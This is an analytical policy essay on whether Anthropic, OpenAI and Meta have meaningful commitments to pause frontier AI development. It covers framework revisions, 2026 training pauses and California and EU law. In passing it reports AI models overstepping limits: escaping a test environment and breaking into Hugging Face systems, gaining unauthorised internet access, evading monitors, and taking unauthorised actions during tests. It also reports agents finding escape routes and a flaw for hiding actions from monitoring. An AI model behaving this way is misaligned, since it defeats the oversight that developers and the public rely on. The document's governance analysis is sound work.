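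The October 2024 version had a much broader exception, in a footnote, which an ordinary competitor could trigger. The earlier exception had required something like a rogue state. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

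In May 2025, the main text of Anthropic's framework still introduced it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The first page did not mention the exception.

The company also changed what counted as adequate. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, was meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons. On 14 May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It first used the ASL-3 safeguards that month.

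Anthropic had a plausible reason for the change. It expected the main danger to come from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a successful jailbreak than from an employee stealing the weights. But the timing shows how a company can weaken a promise to stop without altering it. If safeguards fall short of the standard, the company can lower the standard and no longer have a reason to pause.

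The higher levels of Anthropic's framework were never clear enough to enforce. In 2023, Anthropic intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, expecting to fill in the details as it learned more. In March 2025, it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The framework didn't fully specify either the trigger or the safeguards for these higher levels, where a pause would probably have been most expensive.

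By early 2026, Anthropic was also having trouble showing that its models remained below a threshold. On 10 February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It published version 3.0 two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 changed

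The new framework separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations are demanding. For example, the developer of a model that could automate AI research should be able to make a strong argument that even users backed by a powerful state would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using it. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

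Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its safety measures match or exceed those competitors' measures, as far as it can tell what they are.

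Under a third provision, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

These conditions do not require Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and has poor or unknown safeguards, which may be the most likely case. The first condition requires a clear lead, but Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. The second cannot be met if even one competitor is careless.

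Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a lead may also end too soon. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs nine months to make a model safe. If it delays as promised, its competitors may catch up before it finishes, and the duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. That is a lower bar than the "clear evidence" of a lead required for the duty to begin.

Biological and chemical weapons do not trigger either duty to delay, because both duties depend on automated research. A model could therefore raise the danger of biological attack considerably without putting Anthropic under any written duty to stop. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known weapons, and to extend protections at least as strong to uses that could help create new ones. It expects to meet its own industry recommendation for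 the known weapons but does not guarantee it.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports a warning in an updated share filing that Anthropic might soon reach the research threshold. The announcement that Zinner described treated the threshold as already met, based on expected future models.

The duty to delay can begin when Anthropic "will imminently develop" a model, whereas compulsory outside review requires the model to exist already. Depending on how soon the company expects such a model, its filing may have satisfied the first half of the condition for delay. The second half requires clear evidence that the company is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe.

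The first version of this appendix, published by Anthropic in February, contained only the situations and the duties attached to them. After questions from readers, the company added in April that it might also pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is accurate because any company is free to pause its own work. In Jurkovich's terms, a pause outside the listed situations would be admirable but not a duty under the framework. Versions 3.2 to 3.4 kept these conditions, although version 3.4 revised the research threshold they depend on.

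### Was the old framework a promise to pause?

Defenders and critics of version 3.0 disagree partly about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. If it had, the company abandoned its most important promise before having to act on it. Otherwise, version 3.0 mainly made an existing condition more visible.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led work on the new version, defended the change in a post giving his own views. He had also written the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer on if-then commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its framework and had warned in the text that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pause even if others did not, and he held Anthropic responsible for that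 impression.

The footnote supports him, and so does the fact that the framework was always voluntary. Anthropic's board could amend it, and no outsider could make the company keep an earlier version. Anyone who read the whole document in 2024 or 2025 would have known that Anthropic could get out of its promise.

But Anthropic's own descriptions support the critics. In its changelog for the October 2024 version, which contained the footnote, Anthropic referred to "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The introduction to its current framework describes the previous one as committing the company to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is very close to the unconditional promise that Karnofsky says the old text did not contain.

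Anthropic also treated its other commitments as binding at the time. After its first year under the framework, it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It reported the three-day delay as a failure to meet its requirements, which it would have had little reason to do if it considered the framework a loose statement of intent.

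The footnote is also a weak justification for what happened in February 2026, when Anthropic used its power to amend the framework to remove the general promise. The footnote's exception applied if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so creating a serious risk. The current framework describes a similar situation, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, but says this "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the exception.

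The old framework is best described as a real promise with a broad exception, and Anthropic could change that promise after publishing the new text. Such a promise still has some effect, because managers have to plan around it and employees can cite it while it stands, and a company that withdraws it has to explain why. It gives much less assurance about a distant and expensive case, because the company can withdraw it as that case approaches.

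### The arguments for and against the change

Anthropic gave three main reasons for version 3.0 in its announcement. Its ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for asking others to act. The American government had moved slowly on safety and was putting more emphasis on competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that the report's strongest security standard, designed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

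The last reason is the strongest. A company that promises to stop unless it meets an impossible standard has in effect promised to stop, and its competitors have made no such promise. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the framework.

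Ambiguous test results are a weaker reason for dropping the promise, since Anthropic had handled ambiguity at lower levels by applying safeguards as a precaution. The new conditions also require evidence that may be even harder to get. Anthropic can test its own model, but it has to judge a competitor's unreleased models and private safety measures from outside, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

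The biggest change may be in how the framework treats uncertainty. Under the old framework, Anthropic added safeguards when it was unsure how dangerous a model was, but under the new one, neither duty to delay applies if Anthropic is unsure about its competitors.

GovAI cautiously supported the revision. It thought it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also found the new reports and the roadmap of safety goals useful, although they still relied largely on self-reporting. But it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and it thought the revision's overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how the others reacted.

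It is not yet clear whether other companies are following Anthropic's example. Google DeepMind and Meta, which the Future of Life Institute also judged to have retreated on pausing, revised their frameworks two months after Anthropic. This fits GovAI's fear. But OpenAI had adopted its own exception for when competitors are less careful ten months before version 3.0, and Anthropic's footnote was older still, so the companies may all have been responding to the same competition.

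Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. His list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces, also includes Anthropic's spending on computing power and its use of AI to speed up its own research. Together, these complaints suggest that the company is accelerating while reducing its duty to slow down.

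Amodei replied with his own list, which included strict filters on biological content and a delay to the Mythos model. thezvi agrees that these choices were costly. They are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but Calvin's complaint is about what version 3.0 requires Anthropic to do. A company can behave well under a weak rule, but outsiders then have to trust that its leaders will keep making the same choices.

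Anthropic's account of its successes also gives critics an argument that its announcement does not address. Anthropic says that requiring safeguards for launching and training models pushed its teams to develop better ones, including the filters that block dangerous biological content. In Version 3.0, it tries to keep this pressure through the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which it will grade its own progress. But these goals are "not hard commitments". If the teams worked faster because a failure would have delayed a launch, goals that don't delay launches may not have the same effect.

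Karnofsky would probably answer that bad requirements can also misdirect people, and he thought some of the old ones had distorted the company's safety work. A team that must meet a rule written years earlier may neglect a more serious danger that the rule left out. This is a good reason to update requirements, but it does not show that a company should have fewer.

### A dispute over application or validity?

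Much of version 3.0 reads like what Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call a dispute over a norm's application, which threatens the norm less than a dispute over its validity. Anthropic still maintains that developers should have strong arguments for the safety of dangerous models, and it accepts a duty to delay if its close competitors can make such arguments. On this reading, the company accepts a norm that developers should stop together and denies only that the norm requires a company to stop alone.

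The Geneva Protocol offers a precedent, since many governments joined it with reservations that kept their right to use gas if an enemy used it first. But those governments were bound until someone else broke the rule, while Anthropic's duty begins only when it has strong evidence that its competitors are safe or clear evidence that they are far behind. A government with a reservation like Anthropic's would have been free to use gas until it could prove that its enemies would not.

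Anthropic has come close to rejecting outright the idea that a single company has a duty to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology's benefits are great. "Infeasible" might mean only that a good rule cannot work at present, but "undesirable" is an objection to the rule itself. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is far more extreme than inadequate safeguards for one model, and the company would again judge for itself whether it had been met.

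With this change, Anthropic therefore disputes the validity of a duty to stop alone but affirms a duty to stop with others. In terms of Winston's scheme, it still recognises the problem and holds the same value, but attaches a different behaviour to them.

OpenAI has moved towards a similar position. RBC-Ukraine's Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes the company's call for shared capability thresholds. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor their models well enough. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. It also argues that it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future.

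Both companies may be sincere, and a shared duty to stop would be easier for each to accept because its rivals would have to stop too. But neither would have to stop under such a rule until the others agreed to it.

Anthropic has also begun to write about the speed of AI development as a separate problem. In its October roadmap, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company suggests that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep humans in control of the development of new models. These plans could produce a firmer duty than the one Anthropic dropped, or a general intention to slow down that never requires it to stop.

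Mathur reports that legislation proposed by Anthropic's Amodei would let regulators block training, internal use and commercial release when they considered the risks unacceptable. Regulators could then impose the kind of halt that Anthropic no longer promises to impose on itself. This is some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, since a company that only wanted to escape its old promise would have little reason to let someone stricter decide. But the proposal demands little of Anthropic unless lawmakers adopt it.

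## When companies paused in 2026, did their frameworks require it?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped, delayed or withheld some work on their most capable models. Most of these decisions came after something went wrong. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during a test and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests.

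The table covers the five episodes with the fullest public record. Less is known about two withheld releases, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra and a Muse model from Meta.

| Episode | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Authority cited | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on new models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | The company's own safety and security standards | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
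| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level | Astra work that fell short of new controls | From 7 August until each piece of work complied | The Preparedness Framework | Compliance with the new controls |
| OpenAI's second pause | A research model gained limited internet access in September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | The need to strengthen security | Attempts to break out of the research systems, then repairs |
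| Anthropic's summer pause | Two incidents during tests | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Concern about the incidents | New controls, with no pass mark reported |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None, according to Anthropic | The first stage of training for new models | Six weeks | The company's own decision | None reported beyond the six weeks |

Only the restrictions on Astra began with a capability threshold in a published framework, so they are the best test of whether a halting clause can change what a company does.

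### What the framework required for Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development and before release. OpenAI could in principle write a standard quickly and end the halt, so most of the protection depends on whether the safeguards work.

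OpenAI published the framework without a Critical standard. Its appendix gives example safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document about its legal duties that still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Astra then reached the Critical level before the expected update appeared. OpenAI had not promised the update, so it broke no commitment, but it had to settle its Critical standard while already developing the model that needed it.

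It is also unclear when the duty to halt begins. The framework applies it to a model that has Critical capabilities. For a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, the framework calls for extreme caution and additional safeguards during development. OpenAI therefore had to add safeguards as soon as it forecast that level, but arguably did not have to halt.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI had slowed down before it suspected that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face breach by stopping research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It let some jobs resume fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its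 latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed this pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

The framework did not clearly require that pause. Its thresholds depend on the company's estimate of what a model can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model. In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

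The restrictions on Astra, by contrast, were tied to OpenAI's framework. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls but let work that met them continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cites the framework as the reason for safeguards on Astra's internal use.

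On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. On 28 August, the company restarted a large run that it had held back. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental training. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

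OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for 25 days before it made the declaration, so the two days between the declaration and the release are less alarming than they look. A fairer criticism is that the halting clause never had to stop development by itself, because by OpenAI's account, it already had the necessary safeguards on the day it formally placed Astra at the Critical level.

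If the duty to halt began on 7 August, the partial pause may not have satisfied it, because the clause covers "further development" and has no exception for work in a secure environment. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the new controls were the Critical standard, so the duty to halt ended once it had specified them, and only work that did not meet them had to wait. But none of the posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September gives a date on which OpenAI adopted a Critical standard, and on 18 August the company still said it had "defined and started implementing" its stronger security requirements.

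OpenAI also controlled the date of the declaration. Its framework lets it combine test results with "holistic judgment", and the company used August to gather more evidence, including expert-led attempts to use Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. That is a good reason to take several weeks, but any company that decides for itself when a model has crossed a threshold can finish its safeguards before declaring the crossing. The duty to halt would then apply only if the company reached its conclusion unusually quickly or was unusually slow to prepare.

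### What outsiders can verify

| What the framework required | What OpenAI says it did | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The dates of the announcements, but not which work stopped |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated and monitored the work, and protected the weights more strongly | Very little without access to OpenAI's systems |
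| Sufficient safeguards before release | Trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use and limited its advanced cyber functions | How the released model responds to attempts at misuse |
| Published test results and reasons for release | Published a system card on the day of release | The card itself |

The framework calls for OpenAI to identify a way to measure each safeguard and a level of effectiveness for it. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper does not give the level Astra had to reach, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5 percent was a comfortable pass, a narrow pass or a failure that other safeguards made up for.

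OpenAI also published evidence that weakens its case. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Under the framework, the argument for a model's safeguards must still hold given any ability OpenAI discovers in the model to undermine them. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded monitors largely in tests that instructed it to, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This may be enough, but OpenAI itself decided how much weight to give a known weakness.

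OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, so only the board could have overruled them. *Path to Astra* does not mention what the group recommended or whether the board reviewed the release.

Outsiders also had little time to object. On 1 September, OpenAI declined to say when the broadly available version of Astra would come out, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Most of the detailed evidence arrived with the release two days later. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company expanded the system card's account of its limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

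The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had unusual access to OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October.

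The Dukakis Institute, which proposes a public registry of AI systems that have crossed capability thresholds, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI defined the "Critical" level itself and alone assesses whether a model has reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in 2025 that companies across the industry had the same discretion. In Astra's case, the public record shows that OpenAI invoked its framework and slowed some work, but it cannot show whether the company met the framework's standard.

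### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused far more of its work in September, although the incident was apparently much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI says it contained the incident. The company then suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

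Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

The findings suggest that the standard for resuming work in August was too low. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August because it believed its new requirements were in place, then stopped again about three weeks later. The escape to the internet is stronger evidence than new weaknesses alone, which security testing always finds, because the August measures were meant to prevent that kind of failure.

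Whether the framework required the September pause depends on which passage one applies. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it to validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It does not mention stopping in the meantime. But a model at the Critical level must have sufficient safeguards throughout development, and it is hard to see how a company could meet that requirement during such a review without stopping. The news reports do not specify whether the research model was at that level.

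OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Outsiders had also learned about the August pause only once it was over. A duty to pause is hard to enforce if outsiders learn so late that a company has paused or resumed.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. If it was as capable of cyberattacks as its predecessor, OpenAI's framework would have required strong safeguards against such behaviour before release, so the decision is consistent with that requirement. But a company could have made the same decision for commercial reasons, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Reuters did not report how long the delay would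 last or what condition would end it.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic changed its position in August. On 14 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it maintained that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, so the pause may already have been under way when it made that argument. The two positions are compatible if the pause covered only the riskier kinds of training, but a reader in mid-August would have got the wrong impression.

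In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) traces the pause to two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, adds that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations. It built a system to block attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Since April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Nolan does not report any test that the new controls had to pass before training could resume.

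The summer pause was voluntary under Anthropic's own rules. Its framework has no cyber threshold, and its requirements to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research.

The connection to the framework is even weaker for Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a new model. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incident, according to the Greek news site Infocom, which was relaying TechCrunch. A fixed delay also differs from an if-then commitment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that the point of slowing down was to give companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that a fixed delay would miss that point. Six weeks may or may not be enough, and the length does not depend on what the company learns in the meantime.

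ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. In the same remarks, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. These positions are consistent, because a company can fix its own product before selling it without agreeing to a rule for everyone.

### Pausing without a duty to pause

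A practice is something actors regularly do, while a norm is something they expect each other to do. International lawyers have long used this distinction to identify customary law. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice held that frequent or habitual conduct creates a legal duty only if states also act in the belief that the law obliges them. States follow many rules of ceremony, for example, out of courtesy or convenience rather than a sense of legal duty.

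AI companies had several reasons to pause in 2026 that did not depend on any such belief. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems has to fix whatever allowed it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which made another incident more expensive. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause.

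OpenAI's explanations for the pause differ. *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Altman presented the pause as keeping an old promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. If he was sincere, he was describing something close to a duty, though a much looser one than the framework's clause.

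OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training for a few weeks in summer 2026 after their models misbehaved, though only OpenAI had a written duty that plausibly applied to part of its work. This is a reason to doubt that halting clauses caused the pauses. In Stimmer's terms, the companies agreed on an action without agreeing on a justification. If a future model were dangerous but had caused no embarrassing incident, OpenAI's framework would call for safeguards during development, while Anthropic's might not require any delay.

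Public reactions do not settle the question either. Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, but Jurkovich's test requires disapproval of those who fail to act. The clearest complaint in these reports is about the lack of a rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, which it would not need to do if companies already had them.

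### The case that a duty is taking hold

Norms often begin as practices a few actors adopt for mixed reasons, so it would be unreasonable to expect the first round of pauses to reflect a fully formed duty. There is also evidence that the pauses were more than damage control.

OpenAI reports that pausing brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. According to Infocom, OpenAI also considers its pause a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It did not announce in its August and September posts on Astra that it was using its framework's exception for less careful rivals. OpenAI accepted a disadvantage at least for a few weeks, whereas Legro's submarine rule failed as soon as compliance became a disadvantage.

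The two OpenAI pauses also suggest that the company became more willing to pause. After July's break-in, it paused part of its training and let other work resume under new controls. After September's smaller incident, it suspended all training and internal use of its most capable models. Public scrutiny grew between the two incidents and may explain some of the change, but growing scrutiny is also one way a norm gains force.

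Pressure from employees is perhaps the best evidence for this reading. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter and added that next time companies should act before they lose control of anything. If Freedman is right that researchers would leave a company that refused to pause, then refusal carries the kind of social penalty that Jurkovich looks for. The people who build the models would expect companies to pause, even if their employers have not accepted this as a rule for one another. But Axios lists several recent departures from OpenAI without giving reasons, so Freedman's claim remains a plausible guess.

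OpenAI also adopted a rule for pausing work that is more exact than anything in its framework. If its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and the responsible teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers single training runs and tests rather than a whole model, and OpenAI can change it without telling anyone. Still, Legro found that organisations tend to do what they have prepared to do, so a company whose staff routinely stop work may find a larger halt easier to carry out.

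The evidence that pausing is a growing practice is stronger than the evidence that companies have a duty to pause. The clearest sign of a duty would be a company that paused because a model had crossed a threshold, with no recent incident to explain the decision and while a close rival carried on. Astra came closest, but OpenAI made its decision a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when many of the security changes were already under way. The promised revision of the Preparedness Framework will be easier to judge. It could set out the conditions under which OpenAI stopped in September and the tests it had to pass before resuming, or it could leave the next pause to the discretion of whoever is in charge.

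## Which of these duties have lawmakers adopted?

California and New York have both passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Attempts in both states to impose a duty to stop have failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal. The European Union's code of practice includes a duty to stop, though each company judges for itself when it applies.

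The table applies the six questions to California's law, the European measure and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Question | California's SB 53 | Measure 4.2 of the EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
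| To what act? | To write, publish and comply with a framework | To go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable | To set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee |
| On what trigger? | None beyond the size of the model and the company | The risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be | None |
| Who decides? | The company chooses its promises, and the attorney general can sue over a breach | The company, by criteria it sets; the Commission can challenge it under the AI Act | Each company |
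| With what exceptions? | The company may revise its framework and redact sensitive details | None in the measure itself | None stated |
| How could an outsider check? | Published documents, reports to the state, and whistleblowers | Mainly through reports that go to the Commission | Through the auditor, if anyone publishes the findings |

### How California enforces a company's own promises

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025, which relies on disclosure instead of a ban. A large developer's framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, secures model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models that only its staff use. The company must also keep the document current, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. Because the law doesn't dictate what the framework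 says on these subjects, a company that rarely used outside evaluators could comply by writing that it rarely used them.

SB 53 does not directly order a company to stop. The closest passage requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A company could describe this review accurately and still approve every model. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee. But findings explain why a legislature acted, and this finding does not create a duty of care.

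A company's framework can still create a duty to stop, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. Suppose a framework promises that the company will not release a model above a certain threshold until an outside red team has tried and failed to break its safeguards. If the company released the model without that test, California's attorney general could sue it for violating the framework. The state would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or had hurt anyone. If the framework said only that the company "may consider" a red-team test, releasing the model without one would not be a breach.

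In Abbott and colleagues' terms, SB 53 makes a company's promises more binding and gives an outside party some authority over them, but lets the company decide how precise they are. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because an exact halting clause exposes them to a lawsuit far more than a loose one. But the maximum penalty is modest. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it is one million dollars per violation, which a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars takes in about every half hour. Such a company might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit over a broken safety promise.

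SB 53 also lets a company weaken its promises. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval, and the law sets no minimum standard for frameworks. SB 53 therefore permits changes like Anthropic's revision of February 2026, provided that the company explains them. The Seoul signatories had already promised to explain such changes but did not always do so, and SB 53 adds a legal obligation to do it.

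It is less clear which document the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate compliance document, but their halting clauses are in the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. If a court decided that only the compliance documents counted, the attorney general might be unable to enforce those clauses directly. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. This ban might cover a halting clause that the company never meant to follow, but it excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

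Outsiders will not always see enough to spot a breach, because Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements help an investigator after an accident more than a reader judging whether a model is safe to release.

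### The European Union's duty not to proceed

Independent experts drafted the European code of practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most capable models. The code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. The company may have to add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it, and then assess the risks again.

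Measure 4.2 covers more than most of the companies' own halting clauses. It applies to development, release and internal use, and signatories cannot avoid it by arguing that competitors are less careful. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but in February 2026 it dropped its general promise to stop unilaterally. The rule it accepted in Europe is therefore stricter, on paper, than its own framework.

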